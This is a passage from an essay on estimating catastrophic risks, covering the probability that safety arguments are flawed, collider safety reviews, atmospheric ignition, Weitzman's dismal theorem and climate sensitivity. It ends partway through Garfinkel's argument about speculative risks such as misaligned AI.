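It is uncertain how well these rates apply to a new technology. Researchers had measured each of Bailey's quantities at least five times, so there was a reasonable chance that someone would notice an error, whereas the first test of a new device has no earlier results to compare with. Bailey expects measurements at the frontier to have heavier tails, because every change in method can introduce new errors. On the other hand, engineers often add a safety margin, as Bravo's designers did with their upper limit on the yield, while a physicist reporting a best estimate would not. Shlyakhter warns that data on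 past misunderstandings cannot prevent a misunderstanding of a significantly different situation. A planner dealing with an unprecedented technology therefore has good reason to distrust the thin tails of the normal curve, but has no comparable record from which to choose u.

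## The chance that a reassuring calculation is wrong

Some disasters have never happened, so nobody can check old estimates of their probability against a record of outcomes. Such an estimate depends entirely on an argument. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the argument is sound. A planner needs a probability that also accounts for the chance that the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues show how to work it out.

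They write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The rules of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where

- P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe;
- P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report;
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound;
- P(not A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, or 1 − P(A);
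- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In their example, the report looks very solid, and a reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The reader thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and again says one in a thousand. So

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. Even if a report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, making P(X|A) zero, the second term remains.

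The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Adding one in a million to a 10 percent risk makes no practical difference. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth analysing either, but the same chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

### Where arguments fail

To judge an argument's reliability, Ord and colleagues split it into a theory, a model and a calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts from a theory of gravity. She builds a model by choosing positions, speeds and masses and deciding whether she can ignore the other planets, and then she calculates. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

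P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct. If each factor were 99.9 percent, the argument would still have about a 0.3 percent chance of failing.

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was only 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The paper's example of a failed model is Castle Bravo. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

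Evidence on how often such failures occur is indirect. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, even though they know a mistake can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Ord and colleagues conclude from figures like these that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess, and that one flawed argument in a thousand is optimistic.

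None of this measures how often safety reports about catastrophes are wrong. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher than the retraction rate, but few biomedical papers get as much scrutiny as a report on whether a machine could destroy the Earth. One in a thousand is a defensible round number, but the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

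### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started up, some people worried that it might create black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm this fear but started another by mentioning strangelets, even though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

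A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, negatively charged strangelets to be at least nearly stable, and the collider to produce one. The strangelet would then have to survive slowing down, fuse with nearby nuclei, and keep growing until it consumed the planet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a positive charge or a quick decay would make it harmless. Kent writes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but that if those three held, the rest would be plausible too.

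In a review commissioned by Brookhaven, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physical laws firmly excluded a catastrophe. They and others also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray that hits a nucleus at rest throws the debris forward at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in an accelerator can leave a slow strangelet, which is more likely to react.

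Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, closed the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. The three physicists used the observed supernova rate to put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

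Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which they say would easily overshadow the 2 in a billion. But the chance of a flawed argument has to be multiplied by P(X|not A) before it can be compared with the chance of a catastrophe. Their conclusion may well be right, though it requires P(X|not A) to be more than about one in 1.5 million, so that the product exceeds 2 in a billion.

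Experts misinterpreted the bounds. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent points out that a risk of 2 in a billion a year is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 for the ten-year life of the machine left "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it and said that they would not judge what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the government to reconsider its authorisation in light of the revised review.

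Kent also multiplied the bounds by a world population of 6 billion. The supernova bound then allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and the most cautious bound in the revised review allowed up to 60,000. These are upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), an earlier paper, described ways in which strangelets might evade the astronomical bounds. Kent acknowledged in it that these loopholes did not affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

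### Evidence that only survivors can see

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out a different weakness in the appeal to nature. The Earth's survival for more than 4 billion years does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only ever find that their own planet has survived. If such events had destroyed nearly every planet, the few remaining observers would see the same record that we do. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

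One remedy is to use the survival of other planets and very old stars as evidence, since we would still be alive if they had been destroyed. This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a state of lower energy. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the Earth's date of formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. The calculation gave an upper limit of about one catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9 percent confidence. Since the Brookhaven review suggested that nature produces dangerous events at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

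In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that this correction contained a fundamental error of its own. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its next few billion years does not depend on when it formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. The inference works only if a catastrophe also prevents later planets from forming. An asteroid or a passing strangelet would not do that, but vacuum decay would, so the argument still holds for vacuum decay, where it was most needed. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, which falls to 10 under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review. The limit would then be one in 10 billion a year.

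Ord and colleagues stress that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety argument before anyone noticed the selection effect. This is a fair example of experts missing something important, though the flaw affected only part of the argument. The strangelet bound came from supernovae, and most stars could explode without killing the observers who count them. The corrected figure was also lower than the earlier bound, and nothing suggests that the flaw had concealed a danger.

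### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons at higher energies than earlier colliders. According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, it could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed a black hole evaporating. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examines what would happen if they did not evaporate.

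They first argue that black holes would evaporate. Several derivations lead to Hawking radiation, and a broader principle of quantum mechanics is that a heavy object decays unless some conservation law protects it. A black hole made from ordinary particles has no such protection and should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

Suppose that the black holes are stable and do not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge or the similar charge that quarks carry. Cosmic rays would make such holes too, and a charged hole would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so if these holes were dangerous, we would have seen the effects long ago. A dangerous hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, but both processes follow from similar quantum principles. If those principles failed altogether, the holes would stay charged and the evidence from cosmic rays would apply. The two arguments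 therefore support each other even though both rely on similar principles.

Giddings and Mangano then suppose that neutral, stable holes do exist. How fast they would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow dangerous. If it is larger, growth could be faster, but cosmic rays would also have put such holes into white dwarfs and neutron stars, extremely dense stars that the holes would have destroyed. Astronomers know of many that have lasted a billion years or more, which rules out distances above about 1.5 nanometres. Between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, both arguments apply. The calculation assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. It also avoids most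 of the selection effect, since distant stars could have died without harming us.

Giddings and Mangano concluded in the paper that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that low can only be P(X|A), because nobody can be that confident of having made no mistake.

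Ord and colleagues calculate how small P(X|not A) would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. They take the loss to be 6.5 billion deaths and suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. The flaw term must then be no more than

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

If the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument must be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be acceptable. "Probing the Improbable" argues that it is too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and concludes that the collider's safety report should not be the last word.

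The conclusion depends heavily on the guessed value of P(X|not A). In their opening example, Ord and colleagues put it at 0.1 percent, and with that value the LHC would pass, but it would fail badly under a stricter standard. Kent calculates that to be consistent with radiation policy, the risk would have to be at most about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations are given no weight. With the same one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, P(X|not A) would then have to be below one in 100 billion, and it is hard to see what argument could establish that.

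### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists had faced a similar problem in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that the question caused "great excitement".

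Bethe estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe a meeting that summer at which Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium research in Chicago, agreed that they needed experiments to exclude the danger. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 without those measurements.

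A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the theoretical case in a classified report, LA-602. A fusion reaction can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Lacking data, the three assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted about as often as their size allowed, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most favourable case for ignition. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, falling below 3 near 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

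The factor became small only at temperatures that would require bombs much larger than those then under consideration, but Teller was already planning such bombs. The authors admitted a "distant" possibility that burning might spread in some more complicated way. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause worldwide contamination. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

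Later checks strengthened the argument. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979, physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting the ocean would take a 20-million-megaton bomb, even if the water contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does. The ignition argument is also less fragile than the 30-step argument for RHIC because it depends mainly on one comparison of rates, with the unknown quantities set to make ignition more likely. A small error therefore could not reverse its conclusion at the temperatures that bombs produce.

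In a 1959 interview, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent could find no basis for such a number in LA-602. In 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. A figure of that size makes more sense as a guess at the chance that the calculation was wrong than as its result, but there is no evidence that Compton meant it that way.

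### Objections to the method

The most serious difficulty is that P(X|not A) is a guess. Ord and colleagues accept this and say that crude estimates are enough to change how we should view very small probabilities. That is true if the estimates lie within a reasonable range, but the range can be very wide. If P(X|not A) in the opening example were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the answer would be about 2 in a billion, only double the reported figure. The formula shows which number a safety report has left out and how small that number must be, but it cannot show that the risk is higher than acceptable.

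An argument can also be flawed and still reach a true conclusion. The selection effect at RHIC is one example, and LA-602 offers a milder one. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 omits the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Nuclear tests later doubled the relative amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, but this reaction could not spread by itself, so the conclusion about ignition stood. The formula already allows for such cases, since most of them make P(X|not A) small. The objection therefore applies only to people who assume that a flaw in the argument means there is a danger.

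Extra uncertainty could lower a high probability estimate, but it would probably raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other value is higher.

Some critics say that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, and the expected losses cancel. This answer does not cover every speculative danger. Physicists have described how running RHIC could destroy the Earth by producing a strangelet, but nobody has described a comparable disaster from leaving it off. Ord and colleagues never say how speculative a mechanism must be before a planner can ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends a similar principle for AI, answers the objection by saying that the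 claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Defenders of the method cannot give that answer for colliders, because the claimed probabilities of a collider disaster are tiny.

The method also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that planners should take reported probabilities at face value. The estimate in the opening example would then be

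0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

still a hundred times the reported figure. The arithmetic is right, but it covers doubt about the method and not doubt about the numbers fed into it. They go too far in saying that the method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed, because a bad guess for P(X|not A) would be enough.

### Years of safe operation

The LHC has run for more than a decade without destroying the Earth, which is evidence against the most extreme fears but provides little evidence about small risks. If the chance of destruction were 18 percent a year, the Earth would have only about a 5 percent chance of surviving 15 years. Survival would be almost certain at one in a million a year, so 15 years of it can't distinguish that risk from zero. The selection effect weakens even the evidence against large risks, because nobody would have been left to record a failure.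 A decade of safe operation also doesn't rule out a slow disaster, such as a black hole that takes millions of years to grow.

The collision data can provide more evidence than survival does, because they test the theories behind the safety argument. A failure to find black holes would count against the theories in which the LHC could make them. But a search for the burst of particles from an evaporating black hole would miss a stable one.

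### Making the argument stronger

If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano come close to this independence by combining an argument from quantum theory with one from the ages of dense stars. Full independence is rare, though, because the same physicists often write both arguments and may overlook the same problem in each.

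Replication catches calculation mistakes and some errors in the model. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They used an improved method for calculating how many black holes the Earth would trap, and considered astronomical sources that earlier work had left out.

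Ord and colleagues also recommend opposing teams. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively while a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and each then criticises the other's work over several rounds. This counters people's tendency to find the answer they hope for. Kent adds that the debate should involve experts with no stake in the experiment, and that society should agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone builds the machine. People who set the limit after seeing the calculation can too easily choose one that the result meets.

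Finally, an analyst can test a model against smaller accidents. If the model also predicts how often minor failures should occur, a few years of records may show that it is wrong. This could work for a factory that has many small leaks for every large one, provided that both have similar causes. It offers little help with strangelets or atmospheric ignition, because nobody has a record of small accidents of either kind.

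## Heavy-tailed losses and expected value

The collider calculations multiplied the probability of a single disaster by a single loss, the death of everyone alive. Most hazards can cause losses of many sizes, so a planner calculates the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. If the losses have a heavy tail (economists often say a fat tail), a few enormous and very rare outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, which can even be infinite.

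### A Pareto example

The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail. Suppose that every accident at a certain kind of plant costs at least $1 million, and that the chance of an accident costing more than x million dollars is

P(loss > x) = x^(−a).

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rarer. Losses above $1 billion are a hundred times rarer than losses above $100 million if a is 2, but only ten times rarer if a is 1. The mean loss is a / (a − 1) million dollars when a is greater than 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less.

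The case a = 1 shows why the mean can be infinite. Losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute about $2.3 million to the mean. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so they contribute another $2.3 million, as does every further tenfold range. There are infinitely many such ranges, so their contributions add up without limit.

Real losses have a limit, and a planner can cap them. The table gives the mean loss if every loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap. The highest cap is roughly a year's output of the world economy.

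| Exponent a | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 1.5 | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 1 | $7.9 million | $14.8 million | $19.4 million | infinite |
| 0.5 | $62 million | $2.0 billion | $20 billion | infinite |

A heavy tail is therefore not always a problem. The cap makes almost no difference when the exponent is 2, but it largely determines the expected loss when the exponent is 0.5. The problem is hard to detect from accident records, because the average of any finite list of losses is finite even when the uncapped expected loss is infinite.

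In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) describes a practical way to check whether rare events dominate a policy decision. An official deciding how far from an earthquake fault people may build could first ignore earthquakes with less than a 1 percent chance per year, and arrive at a minimum distance of 100 metres. She then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, she can use it. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy, a situation Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

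### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change might be a case of this kind. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, compares consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption, C, is what remains after climate damage. Weitzman writes C = e^Y, and in his main example Y has a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation s.

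Weitzman asks how much people should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in the future. That depends on how much the extra unit will be worth to people then, which economists call its marginal utility. The usual formula for marginal utility is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value of η, and at that value halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

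If people know s, the expected marginal utility is finite. With η = 2 and Y centred on zero, it is e^(2s²), which is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3. Even a small chance that s is large can therefore account for most of the expected marginal utility.

Weitzman supposes that people do not know s and must estimate it from n observations, which stand for the findings of scientific and economic studies. They begin with a prior, the probability distribution they held before seeing the data, in which the probability of large values of s falls only as a power of s. No finite number of observations can then rule out a very large s. If the prior excluded very large values of s, or if their probability fell fast enough as s grew, the final answer would be finite.

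Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal curve for Y into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same near the centre, but the tail of the Student-t falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. With ten degrees of freedom, which roughly corresponds to ten observations, a result more than five units below the centre is over 900 times as likely as under the normal curve. In Weitzman's argument, the heavy tail follows from the prior and the limited data, with no new assumption.

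The other essential assumption is that marginal utility has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. Each time Y falls by 1, consumption shrinks by a factor of 2.7 and marginal utility grows by a factor of 7.4. The probability also shrinks, but by a smaller proportion each time. If it falls as the tenth power of Y's distance from its central value, the product of probability and marginal utility starts to grow once consumption is below about 0.7 percent of its central level, and never stops. Expected marginal utility is then infinite, and so is the expected loss of utility.

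The infinity comes from futures in which people have lost more than 99 percent of their consumption, and nobody has evidence on how to value those futures.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, which represents the end of civilisation. He derives D from a number λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption against the risk of that end. With η = 2,

D = 1 / (1 + λ).

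Studies of how people trade money against their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, which makes D about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman presumes that λ should be much higher for civilisation as a whole, and uses 1,000 as an example. Formally, his theorem is that for any finite amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ increases without limit.

The choice of λ also matters at ordinary values. In this model, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe is qλ / (1 + qλ). For a 0.5 percent risk, this share is 33 percent when λ is 100 and 83 percent when λ is 1,000.

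### Narrow conditions and arbitrary bounds

Nordhaus objects that an infinite loss requires a very heavy tail, very strong risk aversion (a high η), or both. In his simplified model, 1/C has a Pareto distribution, and the expected loss of utility is infinite only if η is at least one plus the Pareto exponent. To estimate the exponent, he looks at falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than 15 percent gave an exponent of about 4.2, and falls of more than 70 percent gave about 2.4. Even with an exponent of 3, η would have to be 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally find.

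These figures are much less informative about a global disaster than about national ones. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and when its economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade and send aid. Nordhaus also applies the heavy tail to consumption, whereas Weitzman applies it to the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's choice makes a near-total loss far more likely. The exponent is lower for the largest falls, which may mean that the tail gets heavier further out, but that estimate is uncertain.

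Nordhaus also objects to the utility function. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller, because zero consumption counts as an infinite loss. Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, pointing out that Nordhaus used the same function in all his own models, so if it fails at extremes, his results are fragile too. This is a fair point against Nordhaus's models, but it doesn't make an infinite loss more believable.

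Weitzman later called an infinite price on a unit of carbon "an absurd result" in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), and conceded that something must be very wrong with the underlying model. The tail may not be as heavy as the theorem requires, or the utility function may not apply near zero consumption. The worst outcomes may also lie so far in the future that discounting offsets their size.

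An analyst can easily replace infinity with a finite number, but the answer then depends on an arbitrary bound. Weitzman agrees, and considers the main lesson to be that the number may be huge and nobody knows how to set the bound. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that cutting off the tail makes no difference, but it gives little help to a planner who has to choose a number.

Nordhaus suggests that physical evidence could set the bound. Over the past 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide in an Antarctic ice core rose and fell together. Warming also raises carbon dioxide, so this relationship overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and gives an upper limit. Nordhaus puts that limit at about 11°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and would cut off the distribution at around 12°C.

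Weitzman answers that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) applies the damage formula from Nordhaus's model to 10°C of warming and gets a loss of only 19 percent of output, though Weitzman notes that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman, 2011), a chapter from the same year, compares two formulas that give the same damage at today's level of consumption. The first assumes that richer people can largely make up for the harm with extra wealth, while the second assumes they cannot, because the harm is to things such as health and biodiversity. Even with no heavy tail in the calculation, people would give up 0.4 percent of present consumption under the first formula and 7.5 percent under the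 second to avoid 4°C of warming in 150 years.

In 2011, Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense, and that once it has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman's own figures illustrate this. If greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5°C of warming would be 25 percent under his heavy-tailed curve and 29 percent under his normal curve. For at least 10°C, the chances would be 3.2 percent and 0.1 percent. If 5°C is already disastrous and the loss beyond it has a limit, the normal curve could justify more action than the heavy-tailed one, so the argument for cutting emissions does not depend on the dismal theorem.

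### Climate sensitivity as a test

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values.

Feedbacks are what make high values hard to exclude. Without them, doubled carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. With a feedback factor f, the warming is

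S = 1.2 / (1 − f).

A feedback factor f of 0.6 gives 3°C of warming, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C, so modest uncertainty about f becomes large uncertainty about warming. The shape of the assumed probability curve also matters. Weitzman fitted a Pareto curve and a normal curve to the same median of 3°C and the same 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. Warming above 10°C was 20,000 times as likely on the Pareto curve (1.4 percent) as on the normal curve (7 in 10 million).

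For the dismal theorem paper, Weitzman used 22 studies that the IPCC had cited. He averaged the warming that each study gave a 5 percent chance of exceeding, and got 7°C. He also judged from the studies that there was about a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. To allow for carbon that warming might release from soils and permafrost, he added 0.067 to the feedback factor f, which raised the 5 percent level to 11.5°C and the 1 percent level to 22.6°C. He rounded these to 10 and 20°C and called the numbers "unbelievably crude".

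Nordhaus criticised the averaging because it can overstate uncertainty. If one study estimates a quantity from 10 observations and another from 10,000, averaging their error ranges gives a wide range, even though the combined data are slightly more precise than the larger study alone. Weitzman replied that the climate studies were mostly different models, not repeated samples from one correct model. In the 2011 chapter he allowed both for independent evidence, which thins the combined tail, and for processes that all the studies leave out, which fatten it.

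In 2020, Steven Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates. Their main 90 percent range was 2.3 to 4.7°C, and the upper end rose to 5.7°C under less favourable assumptions. The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, kept the best estimate of 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Its very likely range, meaning at least a 90 percent chance, was 2 to 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper limit.

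The level that Weitzman gave a 5 percent chance of exceeding has therefore dropped from 7°C to roughly 5°C. The feedback formula magnifies this drop at higher temperatures. Adding his 0.067 to the feedback that produces 5°C gives about 7°C, instead of his 11.5°C. This is an illustration, not a new forecast, because the narrower range does not cover the separate uncertainty about released carbon.

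Work from 2025 supports higher estimates of climate sensitivity. James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the satellite record of how much more energy the Earth absorbs than it gives off. Both results count against the lowest values, but neither suggests a sizeable chance of 10°C.

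Much of the tail in Weitzman's estimate thus reflected what scientists did not know about the climate. More evidence thinned it, even though the best estimate did not move. In the plant example, the accidents themselves are heavy-tailed, so studying them would measure the tail without shrinking it. Weitzman's model allows learning to thin the tail, but he expected learning to be slow compared with the build-up of greenhouse gases. The new evidence might also have confirmed the high values, so a planner can't count on evidence being reassuring. And narrowing the range for temperature does little to show how much harm each degree would do.

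### From the tail to a budget

Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem does not include policy. It concerns the value of a risky future, but a planner needs to know how much of the risk each option would remove. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect the choice of an asteroid defence, however much damage they would do. In Weitzman's model, the value of an option that removes part of a risk again depends on λ. Cutting the chance of a life-ending catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.4 percent would be worth about 9 percent of consumption when λ is 100 and about 50 percent when λ is 1,000.

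An infinite expected loss doesn't help to divide money among several hazards either. Besides climate change, Weitzman lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation as possible catastrophes of comparable size. If the theorem applied to all of them, each could justify spending almost the whole budget on it. He ranks them by judgement, and considers climate change the most worrying because there is so little experience to constrain estimates of it. He puts the chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries at about 10,000 times that of a large asteroid impact. That comparison uses his estimate of a 1 percent chance of 20°C of warming, which now looks much too high.

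His practical advice is mostly about the worst cases. He wants researchers to spend less effort refining the most likely outcome and to run many more simulations of extreme ones. A batch of 1,000 random runs will miss a one-in-10,000 outcome about nine times in ten. He also recommends research into emergency methods of cooling the planet quickly. Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, makes that case at greater length, but grants that some reasonable assumptions still favour tightening emissions controls gradually.

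The tail can dominate a decision even when nothing in the calculation is infinite. With the lower value of λ, a 0.5 percent risk was enough to justify giving up a third of consumption. But that figure depends on the probability, λ and the assumption that the money would remove the whole risk, none of which comes from the theorem. Weitzman says his principle gives no easy answer to how much catastrophe insurance to buy. As a crude benchmark, he notes only that the United States was already spending about 3 percent of its national income on a clean environment.

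## The argument that most alarms fade on closer study

Anyone deciding how much to spend on guarding against a catastrophe needs a probability for it. One argument for a low probability is that most alarms prove unfounded once people have looked into them. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, accepts something close to that claim but does not conclude that planners should relax. He argues that worry fades when people can study a danger well but persists when they cannot, so a sensible person may end up most worried about the dangers that are hardest to study.

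### Garfinkel's argument

The argument concerns existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Its first premise is that when someone first hears the case for a proposed catastrophe, a credence of around 10 percent that it is a major risk is reasonable in a few cases. A major risk here means one that would look highly probable to a person with far better evidence and arguments. Garfinkel's example is overpopulation, which many serious people feared in the 1960s and 1970s. They turned out to be wrong, but he thinks 10 percent might have been reasonable for someone who had just heard about *The Population Bomb* and noticed how many experts agreed with it.

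The second premise, which follows from the first, is that full clarity would probably reduce the worry. Someone who is 90 percent confident that a danger is not a major risk should also be about 90 percent confident that good enough evidence would show this.

The third premise is that some dangers are much easier to study than others. Climate researchers have models with some record of success, evidence of past temperature changes, and precise concepts such as sea level. In 2022, people studying misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, had to rely on ambiguous terms, loose analogies and observations of systems that might differ greatly from later ones.

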